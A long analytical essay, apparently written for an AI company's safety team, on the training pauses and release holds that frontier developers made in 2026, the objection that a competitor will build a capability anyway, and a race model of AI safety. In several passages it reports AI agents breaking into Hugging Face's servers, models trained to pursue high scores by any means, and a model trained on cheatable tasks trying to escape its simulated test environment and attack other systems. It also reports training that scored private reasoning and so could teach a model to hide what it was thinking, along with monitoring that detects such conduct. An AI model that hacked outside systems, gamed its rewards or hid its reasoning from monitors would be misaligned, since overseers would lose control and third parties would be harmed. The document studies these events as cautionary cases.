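Anthropic introduced a second check, a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (how far it acts as its developers intend), before letting agents based on the model work widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behavior appeared only after this review, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization. The case also suggests that a hold has to last at least as long as the testing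 takes, because a day isn't long enough to learn how an agent behaves on a task that takes a week.

Less than four months after the Mythos Preview announcement, a second company had a model that worried US officials in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July, officials had decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's newer models. OpenAI had to delay the full launch and split the model into restricted tiers. The administration published few rules for these decisions, so outsiders can't tell how closely the models matched.

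In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked dangerous tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. The April decision therefore delayed general access to this class of model by about two months and changed the terms of access.

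### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI stopped some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. It first suspended the activities most like the one that had gone wrong, which were all runs in its research clusters where a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, including some training of Astra, which had played no part in the attack.

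Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July 30, chief executive Sam Altman had said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. The pause therefore began before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about how dangerous Astra was.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Began pausing training after the Hugging Face incident |
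| August 7 | Announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, and suspended Astra work that fell short of new security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week halt and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the largest run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| Later in September | Released GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced security abilities |

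Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches it for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and write working attacks that use them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

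According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August 7 finding was based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI acted once it could no longer be confident that Astra met neither condition, rather than waiting for proof that it met one. This is a good standard for a safety team to copy, because proving that a model is dangerous can take weeks, and during that time the developer would be running the model under rules meant for a weaker one.

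Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. So it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra built a complete attack on a well-defended browser that took effect when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

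These results are impressive, but they cover one browser and one operating system, and the first condition refers to "many" systems. OpenAI had to judge whether the examples were enough, and it chose the stricter label. Another company with the same results and a launch date to meet could have chosen the less strict label without obviously breaking the rule.

The framework commits OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow, rather than halt, Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Work that already met the new security rules continued.

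When OpenAI confirmed the Critical label, it already had the safeguards it considered sufficient and had restarted its largest run four days earlier. The promise to halt therefore probably never operated as written. OpenAI stopped work mostly because of the July break-in and the new security rules it wrote that summer.

#### What it took to resume

OpenAI held back the largest run while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence that the models were aligned. It moved safety-related work to the new, more secure systems first. This is worth copying, because pausing safety research as well would delay the work that could end the hold.

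New monitoring was one of the conditions. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring requires computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, though the share varied considerably by type of work. Inference means running a model rather than training it, so the figure is not a share of OpenAI's total computing.

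OpenAI restarted the run on August 28 because, it said, the new safety and security requirements were in place. It later published encouraging test results for Astra, including results from the test with planted targets described earlier. In another test, software denied Astra approval for an action, and Astra never tried to get around the denial.

A single alarming event and a few days of testing were enough for OpenAI to stop the large run. The evidence for resuming took longer to gather, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran most of them and decided what counted as passing. It did not announce a score that the smaller runs had to reach before the large one could restart. Astra's attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation give some reason to doubt that OpenAI's tests covered enough situations.

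Outsiders had no agreed standard for checking OpenAI's decision to restart. That doesn't mean OpenAI restarted too early. Nobody has reported that the resumed run caused harm, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

OpenAI also had reasons to pause that had little to do with any test. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Several senior safety staff had already left. A safety team whose members can easily find other jobs has some influence even if its advice is not binding, but only while executives want to keep them.

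### Anthropic's August report and November delay

On August 14, a week after OpenAI's finding about Astra, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. The company raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. Axios reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report.

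Anthropic also described an internal system it called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff used it heavily for programming and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That decision is evidence of restraint only if Anthropic would otherwise have released the model, and the company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell. Mowshowitz could think of several good reasons for keeping Model 2 private, including danger, specialization and the risk of speeding up competitors.

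Model 2 could still be stolen while it was kept internal. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's security plan left attacks by national governments out of scope, although a stolen copy of Model 2 could do great harm. The report expressed less confidence in its assessment than before, partly because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models.

On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended the riskier reinforcement learning tasks on its unreleased models for several weeks. It had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models and, briefly, its own. Most of the training had resumed by then, but some high-risk tasks still needed human review or an updated monitor.

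The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the August report concerned a pause on Anthropic's most capable models, while the company had suspended a group of training tasks. But anyone who compared the companies in mid-August would have concluded that OpenAI had stopped and Anthropic had not, when both had halted the parts of training they considered most dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, found that the two companies also gave similar accounts of what had gone wrong. Both blamed training tasks that had taught models to pursue a high score by any available means.

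In late November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After the summer's pauses, a well-known commentator who posts as Roon had urged developers to act "proactively" next time, and the delay was at least an attempt to do so.

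The announcement came before pretraining had begun, so there was no model to steal, test or misuse. Some news reports understated how early this was by describing it as a delayed release. Among holds by frontier developers, this one comes closest to a decision about whether to build.

Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was now transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Staff transfers are probably better evidence of commitment than the delay, because a company can end a delay in a day but needs longer to rebuild a pretraining team whose members have started other projects.

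The essay described two further holds, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of its lead. The effective delay is shorter because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged will recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company had also released two new models on November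 9, so customers had something new to use during the delay.

Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much the delay meant. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was costly and went well beyond a delay. A third expected an employee to speak out if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. Outsiders can't tell a planned gap between training runs from a safety delay unless the company has published its original schedule.

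Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market earlier that month, and they rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that safety benefits a company financially, because rumors about an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had also been circulating that weekend. Still, the example counts against an executive's argument that investors will never accept a six-week hold.

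### Making a hold more than a delay

The best example for a safety team to follow is a lesser-known hold from April 2026. Anthropic was creating new reinforcement learning tasks faster than it could check them. Some tasks rewarded cheating, and others were broken. Software errors had also caused some training runs to score the model on its private reasoning, which could teach it to hide what it was thinking.

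For about a month, Anthropic froze all changes to the tasks it used to train its main models. It rebuilt the software and the review process, and every repaired task had to pass a new check before being used again. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the tasks. Separately, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave each team strict criteria to meet before its members returned to their usual work. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

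This hold had a defined problem, a limited scope and a way to tell when the work was finished. The company later tested whether it had chosen the right problem. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems. Anthropic's public models behaved much less badly in the same simulations.

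The freeze didn't prevent the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, because even a well-designed hold fixes only the problems that people thought to include. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use. The company had also focused less on evaluations than on training, especially evaluations that outside firms ran, which is where its models reached real computers.

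The more famous pauses had looser conditions. Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but Amodei did not say what progress would satisfy it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also wanted companies to use the time to build the serious preventive controls he thought were still missing.

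Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took a more favorable view. She argued that developers need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because someone requires it, rather than a fixed period of delay. This fits how OpenAI handled its research systems, where each type of work could resume once it met the new rules. But someone still has to decide what is reasonable, and a company that decides this alone, while an expensive computing cluster sits idle, is under heavy pressure to find that its safeguards are good enough.

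The developers in these cases also assumed that the model would eventually go ahead. In their public accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic discuss which safeguards they needed and how long it would take to build them, but not whether the world would be better off without the capability or whether a narrower model could provide most of the benefit. Those were among the questions HHS reviewers had to answer about dangerous viruses. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but does not say what evidence would change his mind.

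A safety team can therefore cite these cases to show that a large developer can stop training for weeks and stay in business. The cases give much weaker support to a recommendation never to build something, because no executive in them accepted such a recommendation.

### Thresholds that move

Developers are supposed to set a threshold before any launch depends on it, so that they don't have to argue about what to do when a model reaches it. Reviewers for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, criticized companies for rewriting these thresholds as their models reached them. If a developer can do that, the threshold limits the developer only until compliance becomes a serious burden.

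In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the language of its commitment to pause development if its models showed certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has also reworded its threshold for new biological weapons to cover only models that can substitute for scarce human experts. Such substitution is probably the most important danger, but a model could help an attacker in other ways. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would rewrite its framework, eleven days after finding that Astra might have reached the framework's highest level.

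In their defense, the companies say the original thresholds were guesses. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, when no model came close to the abilities it described. Most of the document still dates from that time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and the dangers it covered were theoretical. It dealt mainly with what a malicious person might do with a finished model, and less with the possibility that an unreleased model would attack another company during a test, as later happened. A company that refused to revise such a document would be following rules it knew were incomplete.

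Tests can also become too easy. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the test can't distinguish it from a stronger model, and Anthropic had the same problem with its own evaluations. If a threshold depends on a test that every new model passes, someone has to replace the test.

The timing and direction of a change to a safety rule matter more than how often companies make one. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons when a particular model is waiting to be released, and should sometimes follow a rule that now looks foolish. He expects them instead to adjust or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act cautiously when a model is plainly dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold,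 and he thought their release decisions had been good up to the time he wrote.

Astra is a partial counterexample to the criticism. OpenAI used the same definition of Critical on September 1 as on August 7, and it gave its own model that label even though doing so brought extra restrictions. A safety team could make this a general rule, under which the company would judge any model already in development by the threshold in force when the work began. A looser threshold would apply only to later models, but a stricter one could take effect at once.

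Two other large developers have also included stopping in their frameworks. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. Allowing other steps leaves DeepMind a good deal of room to continue. DeepMind revised the document twice in 2025, so a team that wants to rely on the commitment should check the current wording.

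Meta made a firmer promise in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. It said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical level, but it defined that level narrowly. The model had to "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, and Meta had to be unable to reduce that risk for the kind of release it planned. If a competitor's model could already help someone do the same thing, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, and the promise might not apply.

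## The objection that a competitor will build it anyway

The exception in Meta's promise reflects an objection that a safety team will hear about almost anything it opposes, which is that a competitor will build it anyway. Many people who want AI development to slow down accept this objection too. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow it. They acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", Axios reports.

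Colleagues who raise the objection may be making any of three claims:

- Refusing changes nothing, because a competitor will build the same capability at about the same time.
- Refusing only delays the capability.
- Refusing makes things worse, because less careful developers will lead.

Each claim needs different evidence, and people can easily switch between them without noticing. A safety team should ask its colleagues which one they mean before it answers.

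### The best case for each claim

The claim that refusing changes nothing is most plausible when the method is public and many organizations want the result. GPT-2 met both conditions, and two recent graduates copied it within months. Frontier models cost far more, but plenty of companies can now train a strong one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China. A company that declines to build a better programming model can be fairly sure that one of these competitors will build it.

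Taken literally, though, the claim gives the public no reason to want the company to build. If the world will be the same either way, the only reason left to build is the company's own revenue. Each additional developer also brings harms that the claim leaves out. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, and a competitor's work on a similar model would not have caused that break-in. Each extra copy of a dangerous model also increases the risk of theft.

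The claim that refusing only delays a capability is harder to answer, because it is often true. It is strongest when the capability would do a lot of good each month and nobody would use the extra time to prepare for the dangers. Suppose the vaccine researchers who wanted the virus model have to wait four months, and meanwhile nobody improves the checks on DNA orders or develops a new treatment. The world then faces the same danger slightly later and has lost four months of vaccine research.

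The value of a delay depends on how quickly people can prepare. The two-month restriction on Mythos Preview gave software makers useful time to fix flaws, but two months would achieve much less against an engineered virus.

Amodei makes the best case that refusing to build makes things worse. He argues that how dangerous AI is depends on the choices of the people who build it, so it matters who they are. A careful company can publish safety techniques that others adopt, and can show that responsible practices are possible. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead. He also says authoritarian states must not be allowed to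 build AI first.

Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but nobody can compare that record with what would have happened without Anthropic. Other developers can make the same argument for themselves. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and all five have a reason to hurry.

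His argument is also about a company's general position, while most recommendations against building concern a specific capability. A company could stay ahead in programming without training on viral proteins or selling an emotionally manipulative companion. The safety team can ask how building the capability would make competitors' versions safer. If nobody can explain that, the company's wish to lead is a weak reason to build it.

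Fear of a less scrupulous rival has misled careful people before. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought, reasonably, that Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. This set off Britain's bomb project and helped create the weapon he had wanted to prevent. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the bomb. By then he believed he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

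### George the chemist

Philosophers have argued about this objection for decades, often using a chemist as the example. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) describes George, who has just finished his doctorate, has small children to support, and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who has no such scruples and will probably advance the research faster.

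Utilitarians judge an action by its effects on everyone's well-being, so they would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong. The answer relies on what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams held that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George's opposition to these weapons may be part of what his life is about, and Williams thought it absurd to expect him to drop it because of what somebody else plans to do. He called that demand an attack on George's integrity.

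Williams did not conclude that people should always refuse. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and a traveler named Jim can save nineteen of them by shooting one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should. He suggested that it may matter whether the people at risk are present, or are hypothetical, in the future or elsewhere. The people a careful AI company might protect by staying ahead are mostly hypothetical, so the company's position is closer to George's than to Jim's.

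Integrity is a good reason for an individual engineer to turn down a project. It is less clear that a company can have integrity in this sense, because it has no life to organize around a conviction. But a company may have made public promises, and employees may have joined because of them.

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) accepted that consequences should decide the matter, and looked for those that people overlook when they say someone else will do it. A chemist who refuses a job in weapons research can look for more useful research. The refusal may also lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it leaves the chemist free to campaign against such work without seeming hypocritical. Someone who takes the job to slow the work down has to deceive people constantly, and may find it hard not to do so outside work too.

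Most of this also applies to AI. A company that declines a project can move the engineers and computers to a different project. Employees who join a dangerous project hoping to slow it down risk the same double life as the slow-working chemist.

Glover admitted that side effects won't always favor refusing. An obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job, while a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a lot. Williams likewise doubted that George's choice would set a precedent, partly because George has no public role. But a leading AI developer has a public role, and competitors and governments notice what it declines to build.

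Glover also described spirals, in which people's choices change what others expect, and those expectations influence further choices. A currency can collapse this way, because each person who stops buying it gives others less confidence in it. Similarly, each company that starts building a new capability could give the others another reason to think the capability is inevitable.

A developer may argue that its own contribution is too small to matter. Glover challenged this kind of argument by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit takes only one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers still have no lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of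 the total harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that cuts everyone's time to prepare by a week can't treat the loss of that week as harmless.

Other harms can't be divided into a separate share for each person involved. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit answered that the two kill the victim together. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if that act alone makes no difference. He defined the people who together cause a harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

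This applies to five companies that each say the other four will build something dangerous. Each may be right about the others, and together they still create a danger that none of them wanted. Parfit's answer gives them a strong reason to stop together, but a weaker reason for one to stop while the other four continue.

Fairness may be another reason not to build the capability. If competitors are holding back, a company that goes ahead takes advantage of their restraint. Glover thought that failing to do one's part is unfair only if it makes things harder for others. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on his essay, replies that people who care about fairness object to the unfairness itself, whether or not it makes things harder for anyone else.

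Some people refuse to take part simply because they don't want to be the ones who do wrong. Glover objected that they keep their own hands clean while others probably suffer for it. A team that recommends against building should therefore estimate who would be worse off if the company refused, and by how much, even if it believes the company has a duty not to take part.

### A simple estimate

To compare the consequences, the team needs to estimate the company's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if the company builds the capability and what happens if it doesn't. A short calculation can show which facts matter most.

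Suppose the company's decision to build a capability makes it available L months earlier than it would otherwise have been. During those months, people have the capability only because this company built it. If it does b units of good and h units of harm each month, the decision adds (b − h) × L units of net good.

After L months a rival would have had the capability anyway. From then on, the company's version adds only the difference between a world with both versions and a world with just the rival's. Call this difference r per month. It is positive if the company's version is safer or more useful than the rival's, and negative if a second version mostly adds harm. If the team looks ahead H months in total, this later period lasts H − L months. The total change in value from building is therefore

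(b − h) × L + r × (H − L)

Suppose b = 3, h = 4, r = 0.2 and H = 30. These are invented numbers, in arbitrary units, to show how the calculation works.

| Months brought forward (L) | Before a rival has it | After a rival has it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 × 9 = −9 | 0.2 × 21 = 4.2 | −4.8 |
| 5 | −1 × 5 = −5 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 × 2 = −2 | 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 | +3.6 |

The break-even lag is five months, so the company should build if the lag is two months and decline if it is nine. In general, when monthly harm h exceeds monthly benefit b and r is positive, the break-even lag is rH / (r + h − b).

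The two-month case assumes that a rival will certainly follow. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-four chance that no rival builds the capability within the 30 months. The expected lag is then

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 30 = 9 months

The total changes in proportion to L, so the team can use this average in the formula. The result is again −4.8, so the company should decline. A chance of only about 11% that nobody follows would bring the expected lag to the break-even point of five months. People who say a competitor will build it usually mean that one probably will, and that uncertainty can reverse the decision.

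The chance that no competitor builds the capability depends on how many could. If five rivals decide independently, each must be about 76% likely to decline for there to be a one-in-four chance that they all do. With twenty rivals, each must be about 93% likely to decline. That is hard to believe when every customer wants the capability, but more believable when few do. But rivals' decisions are connected, because a new law or a public scandal can stop many companies at once.

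The three claims imply different values for L and r in the formula. If refusing changes nothing, L and r are both zero, and so is the total. If refusing only delays the capability, r is zero, and the decision depends on whether the capability does more good than harm while the company alone has it. The claim that less careful developers would lead implies a large r. In the nine-month example, r would have to exceed about 0.43, more than twice the assumed value, for building to be the better choice. The team can therefore ask the claim's supporters what the company's version would do each month to make the rival's version less harmful.

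The formula treats the date when a rival would have the capability as fixed, but building it may make rivals hurry. It also ignores precedent and the possibility that someone steals the model before any competitor could build one. It gives no weight to duties not to take part, so it doesn't address Williams's objection. The monthly averages can also be misleading, because a new hacking skill probably does most of its harm before people patch their software, and for a virus model, most of h may come from a small chance of a catastrophe.

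Anyone can also choose numbers that produce the answer they want, so the team would do better to calculate the break-even lag and ask colleagues whether they think the real lag is longer or shorter. Colleagues can at least check their answer against evidence.

### How far behind competitors are

Rival lag is the time between when one developer has a capability, or could have it, and when the next developer has it. It is usually a few months between leading American companies. Officials judged that OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview in under four months.

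Chinese and open-weight models are somewhat further behind. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization that tracks AI progress, used an index combining many capability tests and found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

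*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports an analysis of AI hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute. On 70 tests of narrow skills, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. The time gap was somewhat longer on extended tasks in simulated networks.

| Comparison | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models behind best closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
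| Chinese models behind American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Recent open-weight models behind closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, reported by Clark |

These estimates fall on both sides of the five-month break-even point in the invented example, so the answer could depend on which comparison the team uses. The nearest American rival matters most if the danger is that a competing company will also sell the capability. If the danger is that criminals will run a model without safeguards, the team should look at open-weight models.

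Other figures are less useful because they measure performance rather than time. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A team can't put either number into the formula, since closing the last 3% might take a week or a year.

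The gap may also widen again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation.

A single estimate of how far a competitor's model lags can hide large differences between skills. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was well behind at exploiting software flaws. The size of that gap is uncertain because CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on one test with 41 tasks. A safety team should still look for the lag in the specific capability it is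 worried about.

The lag can be much longer for dedicated products than for general models. About eight years passed between Google's statement that it had withheld face recognition and the discovery that Clearview AI was selling it to police.

#### What copying does to the estimate

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates all of these estimates. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs to train Chinese competitors. Reuters notes that this could undercut American limits on chip sales, because Chinese developers can draw on what American companies have already built.

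If followers learn partly by copying the leader, the measured lag is a poor guide to what would happen if the leader declined. Without the leader's model to copy, they would have to develop the capability themselves or wait for another company to release it, so L would probably be longer than the measured lag. A release also shows competitors that the capability is possible and that customers want it.

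The possibility that followers will copy the company's capability weakens the objection most when the company is clearly ahead and plans to sell access to the public. It matters less if two other companies are about to release something similar, since followers could copy from them instead.

### Technologies that people have left unbuilt

There are a fair number of counterexamples to the claim that somebody always builds a useful technology. In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace lists technologies that people have abandoned, restricted or barely pursued despite reasons to want them. For instance, few scientists anywhere work openly on cloning people or genetically modifying babies. When a scientist in China did edit babies' genes, a court there sent him to prison. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms,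 then agreed on guidelines that ruled some of them out.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has studied such cases. It calls them "resisted technological temptations", meaning technologies that people held back from despite strong incentives to pursue them.

Many of the examples are imperfect comparisons with a single company's decision. Laws, liability and widespread disgust stopped much of the work, but they usually don't hold back the competitors of a company that declines to build something. Nuclear power, another of Grace's examples, was still built, though it spread more slowly than it might have. AI also has unusually large sums behind it. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on investors' expectations about AI.

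Restraint can also be a mistake. Grace points out that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria were killing about half a million people a year.

The history is still useful because even a modest chance that nobody follows changes the estimate a lot. An 11% chance is plausible for a capability that most people find repellent, or for one whose main purpose has a safer substitute, as mirror bacteria do. The chance is close to zero for better programming skills.

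### How rivals make one another less careful

A company's decision to build can also affect how carefully its competitors work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

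A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team also adds a risk of ε to the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

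s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least as large as en, cutting corners never pays and every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
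| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely in each of these cases. Less obviously, information about rivals' progress also makes a disaster more likely, because a team that knows it has a close rival has a stronger reason to cut corners. AI companies share this kind of information almost every week when they publish new test scores.

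The results partly support Amodei's case for having a careful company in front. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to complete safety, so a leader with twice the lead can take twice the precautions. But any leader in the model would do the same, so the result doesn't show that a particular company needs to lead. If one of five hostile teams never enters the race, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50% when the teams know nothing about capabilities, and from 67% to about 60% in the other two cases.

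The model's main limitation for a safety team is that it can't represent a conscientious company dropping out and leaving the race to reckless ones, because Armstrong and colleagues don't let teams choose to stay out and give every team the same attitude to its rivals. They acknowledge other simplifications, such as ignoring that teams might know one another's progress only roughly. They also found an exception to the rule that more teams raise the risk. If capability matters enough and each team knows only its own, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

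The model also treats safety purely as a disadvantage in the race. Commenters in the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* suggested that some safety work makes AI more effective in the real world, and that the model should include a regulator. Real races are longer than the one it describes. AI companies have overtaken one another many times, and after the break-ins of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training even though each had a close competitor. The percentages are therefore useless as forecasts. The model is better used to show why a company should count the effect on competitors' caution as one of the drawbacks of building.

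### The unilateralist's curse

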